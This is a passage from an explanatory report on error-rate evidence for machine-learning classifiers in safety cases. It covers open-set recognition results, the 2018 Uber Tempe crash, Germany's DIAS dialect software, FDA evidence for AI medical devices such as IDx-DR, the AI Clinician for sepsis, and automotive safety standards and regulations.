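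Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) tested several methods on standard image collections. Their own method, Cas-DC, uses one network to decide whether an image belongs to a known class and a second to classify it only if it does. Cas-DC and an older method called Outlier Exposure use examples of unknown classes in training, while another method, ARPL+CS, does not.

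| Known classes | Unknown classes | ARPL+CS | Outlier Exposure | Cas-DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 handwritten digits | the other 4 digits | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| 6 kinds of animal | 4 kinds of vehicle | 0.781 | 0.935 | 0.975 |
| 4 kinds of vehicle | 10 other classes | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.926 |
| the same 4 kinds of vehicle | 50 other classes | 0.824 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| 20 classes of photographs | 180 other classes | 0.640 | 0.722 | 0.724 |

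The third and fourth rows have the same known classes and differ only in the unknown ones, yet Outlier Exposure's score rises from 0.848 to 0.957. In the second row, Cas-DC does far better than ARPL+CS, but its developers trained it on half of the unknown classes, so two of the four "unknown" kinds of vehicle were in its training data. Even with this help, no method gets much above 0.72 in the last row, which is probably the closest to a varied real environment.

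A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good classification. In the animal experiment, Cas-DC had an AUROC of 0.975, but its correct classification rate was only 69% when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images.

None of these figures limits the error rate on other unknowns. If the crossing's rejection rule catches 59 fallen trees out of 59, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such trees. Because they chose to test trees, the result does not cover mattresses, which the network may more often mistake for an empty crossing. If they instead run the rule on recordings of the 60 unlisted obstructions in the log, and it catches all of them, they can claim that it misses at most about 5% of unlisted obstructions in general, because the log is a sample of what occurs at the crossing. This works only if the log is complete and the developers have not already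 used those recordings.

### Rare skin diseases

Dermatology classifiers leave out a particularly large number of conditions because many are too rare to supply enough training images. Together, however, these rare conditions are common. If 10% of patients have an unlisted condition and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of the others, it is right for only 81% of all patients, because it has no correct label for the unlisted conditions. The most worrying error is labelling a rare, serious disease as a common, harmless one.

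In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), Roy, Ren and colleagues designed a stricter test than the one for Cas-DC. They split the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and final testing, so none of the rare conditions in the final test had appeared in training or tuning. This is closer to clinical use than testing a model on the same rare conditions it was trained to recognise as unusual.

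Roy and colleagues also changed how the model learns to abstain. Instead of putting all the rare training conditions into one "other" class, they gave each its own class and trained the model to separate common from rare conditions at the same time. This worked better than leading methods that also used rare examples in training, which makes sense because rare skin diseases have little in common except their rarity, so a single class for all of them is hard to learn. They then scored the model's mistakes using a table of weights meant to approximate clinical impact, since an unnecessary referral to a specialist does less harm than wrongly reassuring a patient.

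The final test still used conditions that somebody had photographed, diagnosed and included in the collection. The result could be evidence in a safety case that the model can recognise some diseases as unfamiliar. To support an error rate, the safety case would also need evidence that the rare conditions in the test occur in roughly the same proportions among the patients who will use the product.

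### The "other" class in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", so its list included both the correct class and a class for unknown objects.

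| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
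| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and the system tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected an object.

The labels led to errors when the software predicted where each object would go. It gave each object a likely goal based on its class, so it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Every time an object's label changed, the software also discarded the record of where the object had been. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software could not use her earlier positions to predict her path after each new label.

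Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians for long enough. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

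Such pedestrians were foreseeable. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, as well as four signs telling people not to cross. The city later counted pedestrians on that stretch of road for the investigators and found 66 in a day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. A hazard analysis that started from the road rather than the software's classes would have had good reason to include somebody crossing there.

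The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, travelling at about 45 mph. By a simple calculation, braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. But the system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms, before beginning to slow gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

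The class list was one of several causes. The human operator, whose task was to intervene in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, rarely checking what the remaining one was doing, and having an inadequate safety culture.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is evidence that Uber corrected a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a combination that nobody has considered.

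An "other" class is therefore useful only if the rest of the system responds to it safely. In Tempe, the software that planned the car's path treated "other" objects as stationary, which was close to the most dangerous assumption possible. At the invented crossing, an "unknown" result has to keep the signal red, and the engineers should test that it does.

### Dialects that are not on the list

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses software called DIAS to identify the dialects of asylum applicants. An applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes, and the software calculates which dialect the person is probably speaking. The office's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, allow this when an applicant has no valid passport or when staff doubt the stated origin, and say that the result can help verify or refute the country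 of origin. BAMF first used the system in September 2017, according to a Bundestag paper that records parliamentary questions.

According to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions, the software covered only five broad Arabic dialects: Iraqi, Maghrebi, Levantine, Gulf and Egyptian. The office had just added Dari, Persian and Pashto, and it planned to add Kurdish. The software also used models of 19 other languages, from Bulgarian to Vietnamese, to help distinguish its target languages from others.

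A later answer, the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023), lists the same Arabic dialects along with Dari and Persian, but not Pashto. Pashto may therefore have been on the list one year and not the next, so an error-rate claim for this software would have to specify the version. If the software finds that an applicant speaks something not on its list, it reports "other language" or "other dialect".

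The government gives these recognition rates:

| Languages | Year of the answer | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialects, 2017 to 2020 | 2022 | about 80% |
| Arabic dialects, after training in 2021 | 2022 | about 85% |
| Arabic dialects, after training in 2023 | 2023 | about 87% |
| Dari and Persian | 2022 | 73.07% |
| Pashto | 2022 | 77.7% |

The government was asked for error rates twice, and both times it replied that none exists in that sense, because the result is only one indication of a person's origin and not proof. This is a weak reason, because an interviewer who has to weigh an indication against an applicant's own account needs to know how often it is wrong. The office used the software 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. If 13% of the results were wrong, about 3,000 people were affected.

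The recognition rates are also hard to interpret. Members of parliament had asked for a separate figure for each dialect, but the government gave a single figure for all five Arabic ones, so the rate for one of them could be much lower. And unless the test recordings included unlisted dialects in realistic proportions, 87% is the rate only for people whose dialect is on the list. Suppose that is the case, and that 5% of applicants speak an unlisted dialect, which the software recognises as "other" half the time. The overall rate would be 0.95 × 87% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 85%. That is only about two percentage points lower, even though half of the applicants with unlisted dialects would get a wrong result.

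The 2022 answer also shows how often the software's report did not support what first-time applicants without a passport had said about themselves.

| Nationality | Not supported in 2021 | Not supported in the first half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraq | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Sudan | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| All nationalities | 22.5% | 23.7% |

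The list has no class specifically for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, which could explain the highest figures, but the figures do not prove it. A report can fail to support an applicant because the person gave a false origin, because the software confused two listed dialects, or because the dialect was not on the list. The list alone can't explain the jump for Yemen, since the government describes no change to its Arabic dialects in that period. The numbers of people may also have been tiny, since the last percentages for Sudan and Yemen exactly match 12 out of 17 and 13 out of 18.

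An evaluation with recordings of people whose origin is certain, including speakers of unlisted dialects, could separate these explanations. In reply to a request for information, BAMF (2022) said that an evaluation was still planned, four years after the first results had been due. In the press investigation *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) judged the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum on constitutional law, warns that people often describe DIAS as neutral and objective although it poses dangers to individual applicants.

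The interviewer is supposed to ask about any contradiction, and in exceptional cases the office can commission a separate report from a language expert. But the government does not count how often this happens, so nobody can say what share of the software's errors these safeguards catch.

### Would a model without a fixed list help?

Newer, open-vocabulary models seem to avoid this problem because they compare an image with any phrases the user types in. Engineers could add "fallen tree" to the crossing's list without collecting images of trees or retraining the model. This would help with the 1.6% of obstructions that are unlisted but appear in the log, although the engineers would still have to test each new phrase.

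A vision-language model still assumes a closed set of classes, but the user's list of phrases defines that set instead of the training data. The model chooses among those phrases, so it does not help with kinds of object that nobody has thought of. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) found that such models often misclassify objects that are not on the list. Adding more phrases did not solve this and made the models worse at their original task.

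A vision-language model can also describe a scene without choosing from a list. It might report that a mattress is lying across the track. But the signal can only be red or green, so other software has to decide which descriptions mean "stop". If that software looks for the words "person", "vehicle" and "animal", the system is again limited to a closed list. If it instead stops the train unless the model describes the crossing as empty, the model only has to detect the mattress, not name it correctly.

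The existing camera could work on the same principle. Developers could train it to detect only whether the crossing is empty, and let the signal turn green only when it classifies the crossing as empty with high confidence. Most unfamiliar objects should then cause delays instead of accidents. The radar, which never needed to distinguish between kinds of object, could check the same condition. The camera could still misclassify a thin branch or a grey blanket as bare ground. Developers would have to measure its miss rate on every kind of obstruction in the log, in their recorded proportions, and add the 0.4% for kinds not yet recorded, assuming the camera would miss them all.

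## What evidence do medical devices offer?

By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. Many are classifiers that can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so medicine has more practice than most fields in judging error rates. The best trials provide strong evidence, but most devices have far less.

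### What regulators require

Most makers of AI-enabled devices use the 510(k) route, which is for moderate-risk devices. The new device has to be substantially equivalent to a predecessor in its intended use, technology and test performance. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the maker can file a De Novo request and has to show independently that the device is safe and effective. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the maker.

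*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 came through the 510(k) route, 22 through De Novo and only two through premarket approval. The 510(k) route does not always require a clinical study, and even a recalled device can serve as the predecessor for a new one. Comparison with a predecessor also allows performance to decline over successive devices. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the last and still count as equivalent, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations without any device failing its comparison.

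Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, explain that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to ensure that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The regulation and the main risk standard, ISO 14971, both define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Neither contains rules specific to machine learning, and the EU's AI Act will add further duties.

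Haimerl and Reich conclude that an error rate alone cannot satisfy these rules, because it does not include the severity of each error. Suppose that model A misses 10 patients and raises 100 false alarms, while model B misses 20 and raises 60. B makes fewer errors, but if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, A's errors add up to 200 units of harm and B's to 260. If a miss does only twice as much harm, A's total is 120 and B's is 100. The maker therefore has to justify how much weight it gives each type of error, as well as the error counts.

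England's health service requires a safety case. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that install it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, and a registered clinician must oversee the work as clinical safety officer. The manufacturer or organisation rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The standards set no maximum error rate, so the manufacturer has to explain how it turned a measured miss rate into a likelihood rating.

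### How the FDA wants makers to measure errors

The most detailed official advice is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the agency published in January 2025 and which is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on a second-tier list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months. The final version will not be binding either.

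Its appendix on performance validation advises makers to write the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan, including the criteria for success, before the study begins. During the study, the people who establish the correct diagnosis should not see the device's answer, the device's users should not see the correct diagnosis, and the developers should not see the test data. Makers should also report any difference between the version they tested and the version they sell.

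The FDA says that a result based only on the measured rate is generally not acceptable as the main analysis, because it ignores chance. A maker can instead compare the lower end of a 95% confidence interval with the target. If each patient contributes several images, the calculation has to allow for that. Suppose 100 patients contribute ten images each, and the device gets either all or none of a patient's images right. The 1,000 images then provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, and the correct interval is about three times as wide as one that treats the images as independent.

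The appendix also warns about software that rejects poor images before the classifier sees them. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, 80 with clear images and 20 with difficult ones. A device whose classifier detects 76 of the first group and 10 of the second has a sensitivity of 86%. If a second device uses the same classifier but rejects all 20 difficult images, its reported sensitivity is 95%, although it finds 10 fewer sick patients. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the results as if the classifier had got all of them wrong, which would lower the second device's sensitivity to 76%.

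If a clinician makes the final decision, the FDA is more interested in how well the clinician performs with the device than in how well the classifier performs alone. For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors assess cases with and without the device. Such a study tests the doctor and the device together, so its result can't replace an error rate for the classifier. If doctors correct many of the classifier's mistakes in the study, a hospital whose doctors are too busy to check its output will see more errors.

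This kind of testing works poorly for generative models, because they accept open-ended questions and can answer similar ones differently. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered assessing them more like clinicians. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages: a general test of knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirmation in real or realistic clinical conditions. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative device that the FDA had authorised.

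### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. "Autonomous" means that no doctor reviews the images before the patient gets a result, although a positive result leads to a referral rather than a final diagnosis. The FDA authorised the device through the De Novo route in April 2018, and the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for it.

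The evidence came from a prospective study, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The device had to detect "more than mild" disease, which the trial defined as level 35 or higher on an established severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. The investigators set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance.

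Clinic staff operated the device after standardised training. The investigators took the correct answers from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a specialist laboratory. The centre graded wide stereoscopic pictures and cross-sectional scans of the same patients' retinas, taken by photographers it had certified. The reference standard was therefore based on much more information than the device had.

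| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Share of patients with usable images | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The whole interval for specificity is above its target, but the interval for sensitivity starts below its target. Only 198 participants had the disease, and a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least this well in about one such trial in five. The trial supports a claim that the device detects at least 81.8% of cases, but not a claim that it detects at least 85%. Confidence in the 81.8% claim is 97.5% because only the lower end of the interval matters. The investigators would have needed about 1,000 participants with the disease, five times as many, to lift the lower end above 85% at the same measured sensitivity.

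The device gave no result for 3.9% of patients, roughly 33 people. Sensitivity figures usually leave such patients out. If this figure does, and all 33 had the disease, the device detected about 173 of 231 cases, or 75%. This worst case is unlikely. A clinic can also protect these patients by referring all of them to a specialist, though some of those appointments will be unnecessary.

The confidence intervals do not account for differences at another clinic, which might use a different camera, train its staff less well or screen a different population. The share of referrals that are unnecessary also depends on how common the disease is. Nearly 24% of the participants had the disease, and at the measured rates, about a quarter of the people the device refers in such a population are healthy. If only 10% had the disease, about half of the referrals would be unnecessary, even with the same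 sensitivity and specificity.

A single sensitivity figure also counts all missed cases equally, although some patients are much closer to losing their sight. For EyeArt, another autonomous system, *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports a sensitivity of 96% for retinopathy in general and 97% for the sight-threatening kind, which is the figure a safety case needs most.

Trials of newer autonomous devices have followed the same design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a system called AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. As in the IDx-DR trial, the patients had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and experts at a reading centre supplied the correct answers. Three studies are better evidence than one because the device could have failed in any of them.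 But the company that makes AEYE-DS helped write the paper, so an independent study would add more than another study by the same team.

Studies after approval can test whether the result holds for other patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* covers inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, who were probably sicker than the people in the American clinics.

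### If experts disagree, what is an error?

Every figure for IDx-DR counts disagreements with the reading centre. If the centre was wrong about a patient, a correct answer from the device counted as an error. In borderline cases there may be no fact about which grade is correct, because the line between "mild" and "more than mild" is a convention.

The choice of reference standard can matter more than the number of patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review, cites a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard used as the reference. That range of 12 percentage points is wider than the confidence interval in the American trial. A complete error-rate claim for a diagnostic device therefore has to name the reference standard.

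How investigators handle disputed cases also affects the result. Suppose three experts grade 1,000 patients and agree on 900 of them. The device matches the agreed grade for 873 of those 900, and the majority grade for 60 of the 100 disputed cases.

| Treatment of disputed cases | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.0% |
| Count the majority as correct | 6.7% |
| Count every disputed case as an error | 12.7% |

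Excluding patients on whose diagnosis experts disagree makes the device look most accurate, but it is the hardest choice to defend because the device will be used on such patients. A majority vote keeps them in, but three experts who look at the same poor photograph can all make the same mistake. The best remedy is to establish the diagnosis with a better test, such as the scans in the IDx-DR trial or a biopsy for a suspicious mole. Following patients to see who becomes ill can also help, although treatment may prevent the illness that would have confirmed the diagnosis.

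Some investigators instead test whether the device disagrees with experts more often than the experts disagree with one another. This can show that the device is about as good as another expert, which may be enough if the safety target is average human performance. But it doesn't measure how often patients come to harm, because the experts may all miss the same early signs. Where no better test exists, it is sensible to calculate the error rate under each standard that a competent clinician might defend, and to base the safety case on the highest rate.

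### What the authorised devices offer as a whole

Trials like that of IDx-DR are rare. Windecker and colleagues found that the public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. For 218 devices, the documents stated that no such study had been done, and for the other 180 they did not include this information. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective (based on existing records), 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The documents did not give the design of the other 259.

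A sensitivity figure was available for only 183 devices, about a fifth of the total. Some of the others may not need one, since software that sharpens a scan does not classify anything. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave information by sex and only 117 by age, so for most devices an outside reader can't tell whether a device that performs well on average has a high error rate in one group.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the main American register for trials and found them for 34 devices. Four of these trials were retrospective. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, while 28 measured accuracy or another substitute. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and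 would miss any trial that a summary left out.

An accurate device does not necessarily improve health. A highly sensitive screening device, for example, does little good if the patients it refers never see a specialist. In a safety case, an accuracy study can still be the right evidence for a claim about the device itself, as long as another part of the argument covers what happens after the device gives its result.

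### Do recalls show that thin evidence is dangerous?

Two studies use recalls as a sign of problems to compare devices with and without clinical evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls, and 79 of the 182 came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

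Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices in the earlier review, 43 of which their makers had recalled. They adjusted for more differences between devices, including whether the product contained hardware. The last column of the table gives their estimate for a typical radiology device with both hardware and software and no reported problems.

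| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None, according to the documents | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a study are about three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. After adjustment, most of the difference disappears, and the uncertainty is large. For devices whose documents do not show whether there was a study, the estimated risk of recall at any given time is 1.39 times that of devices with one, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk, because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above one.

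Hardware explains part of the raw difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. A pump or scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to a classifier. If its maker is also less likely to publish a clinical study, recalls and missing studies will occur together without either causing the other. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

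They also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice a fault. A device that few hospitals use might never be recalled, however bad it is. Makers may also have done studies that do not appear in the public documents.

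However, the adjusted figures could also be too low. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after launch. If poor testing misses faults, and those faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. Their statistical method also shrinks estimates of weak effects towards zero, which is reasonable with only 43 recalls but makes a modest effect hard to detect.

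The two studies also draw on nearly the same list of devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. They give a regulator some reason to ask for better evidence before launch, but someone writing a safety case cannot use them to estimate how much a clinical study would reduce a particular device's error rate.

### A safety argument for the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. For each patient, it repeatedly suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the York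 method AMLAS to the AI Clinician.

Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team could not define an error as a departure from the correct dose. They used expert opinion and published research to list four decisions that are nearly always dangerous, two that give too little treatment and two that give too much. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in a large set of intensive care records.

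| Unsafe decision | Times it could have occurred | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the body | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

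The safety requirements were constraints against these four decisions. The original AI Clinician made three of them significantly less often than the clinicians did. The exception was the third decision in the table, which had only 661 cases and where the difference could have been due to chance. Because doctors disagree about what counts as low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds.

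They then changed the reward to deduct 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error, and retrained the system. The clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions out of 984,269. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

This argument is a useful example of deriving a model's requirements from clinical hazards and then testing against them, but it has several weaknesses as evidence for an error rate. The counts come from the system's training data, whereas AMLAS calls for separate verification data. The significance test treats every decision as independent, although one patient can contribute many. The requirement also sets no absolute limit. The retrained system still recommends nearly 19,000 decisions that its developers call unsafe, and the argument does not show that this is few enough.

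The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain, because clinicians probably had good reasons for some of their "unsafe" decisions that the records do not show. For example, they may have stopped active treatment of a dying patient. The team tried to exclude such patients but expects that some remained. If many of the "unsafe" decisions were correct, making fewer of them than clinicians did is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

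Festor and colleagues also estimated how much reward each policy would earn. The retrained system scored 90, the original 99.5 and the clinicians 0. They take this as a sign that making the system safer reduced its performance only a little. But the scores are estimates from records of how clinicians treated patients, and they depend on the reward the developers chose. Nobody used the systems' recommendations to treat a patient. The team describes its approach as necessary but not sufficient, and the project did not cover two stages of AMLAS, data management and deployment.

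A short piece of ordinary code could prevent these four errors more simply. Each error depends on a dose and a few measurements, so the code could check every recommendation and stop all 18,929 unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this kind of guard. It should probably ask a clinician to confirm the dose instead of blocking it, because some patients with bleeding around the brain do need unusually high blood pressure. The guard would work only for hazards that the team has defined precisely. Festor and colleagues mention others that they have not yet covered, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure.

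## What evidence do vehicles, trains and aircraft offer?

Transport standards and laws set out how manufacturers should build a safety argument, but they rarely limit how often a classifier may be wrong. Manufacturers usually have to choose the limit themselves and defend it with simulations, track tests and driving records.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often it could arise and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously they must develop and test the part. The level does not specify a permitted rate of wrong classifications.

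A trained component can also be dangerous without malfunctioning if it has learned its task imperfectly. ISO 21448 covers such "functional insufficiencies". Developers look for conditions that trigger them, test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet ones they haven't identified.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, for example, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from Porsche and the Fraunhofer research organisation describe a classifier that listens to tyre noise and decides whether the road is dry. In an earlier version, the chassis control limited the effect of a wrong answer, so the classifier needed only ordinary quality management. The developers then considered loosening those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. That raised the classifier to level B, with the requirement that it never report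 "dry" when the road is not.

The requirement contains no error rate and, taken literally, allows no mistakes. Burton and colleagues found that neither ISO standard offered a general way to validate machine learning, so they wrote an assurance case to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. Unlike the list for the invented crossing, "dry" and "not dry" cover every possible road, so oil or wet leaves can't fall outside these categories, although the software may still misjudge such surfaces. There were too many combinations of tyre, surface and sound conditions to test them all, so experts removed those they considered irrelevant and tested, for example, only the smallest and largest tyres. The argument relies on their judgement that the sizes in between would not produce unexpected results.

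ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Every test of an AI component needs a criterion for passing, and developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle about any inputs for which the component falls short. The standard leaves the limit itself to the vehicle's safety analysis. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to the stop-sign detector from the first section. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then divide by the number it is likely to pass in that distance. To use invented figures, if the car may miss one sign and is likely to pass 50, the detector may miss 2% of signs.

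Such limits need careful wording. One requirement in the example is that, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but the sentence could also be read as allowing false detections in up to 99% of them.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, centres on the safety case. It lists the subjects that the case must address and requires indicators that show whether the case's claims still hold once the vehicle is in service. It does not set a minimum level of performance either.

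### What the law requires

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting them on the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. That much driving is now conceivable. China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. If all of them ran for 12 hours a day, they would reach 30 million hours in about ten months. However, they belong to different companies and run different software, so no single manufacturer could claim all those hours.

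On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. The forum voted on identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country under the 1998 agreement has to put the rules into effect through its own procedures. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the regulation would take effect in roughly one month, but the secretary of the working party behind the proposal told AFP that he expected January 2027.

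Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, and monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. The January draft's performance benchmark was a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

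This benchmark is harder to quantify than the EU's. Accident statistics describe all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and nobody keeps separate figures for the careful ones. A manufacturer that matches the average has therefore not shown that it meets the benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), officials were still drafting guidance in spring 2026 on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide.

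### SMIRK, a complete public safety case

Manufacturers seldom publish their safety cases. A Swedish group of researchers and companies wrote one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator, and published everything, including the code and data. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety case as the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method.

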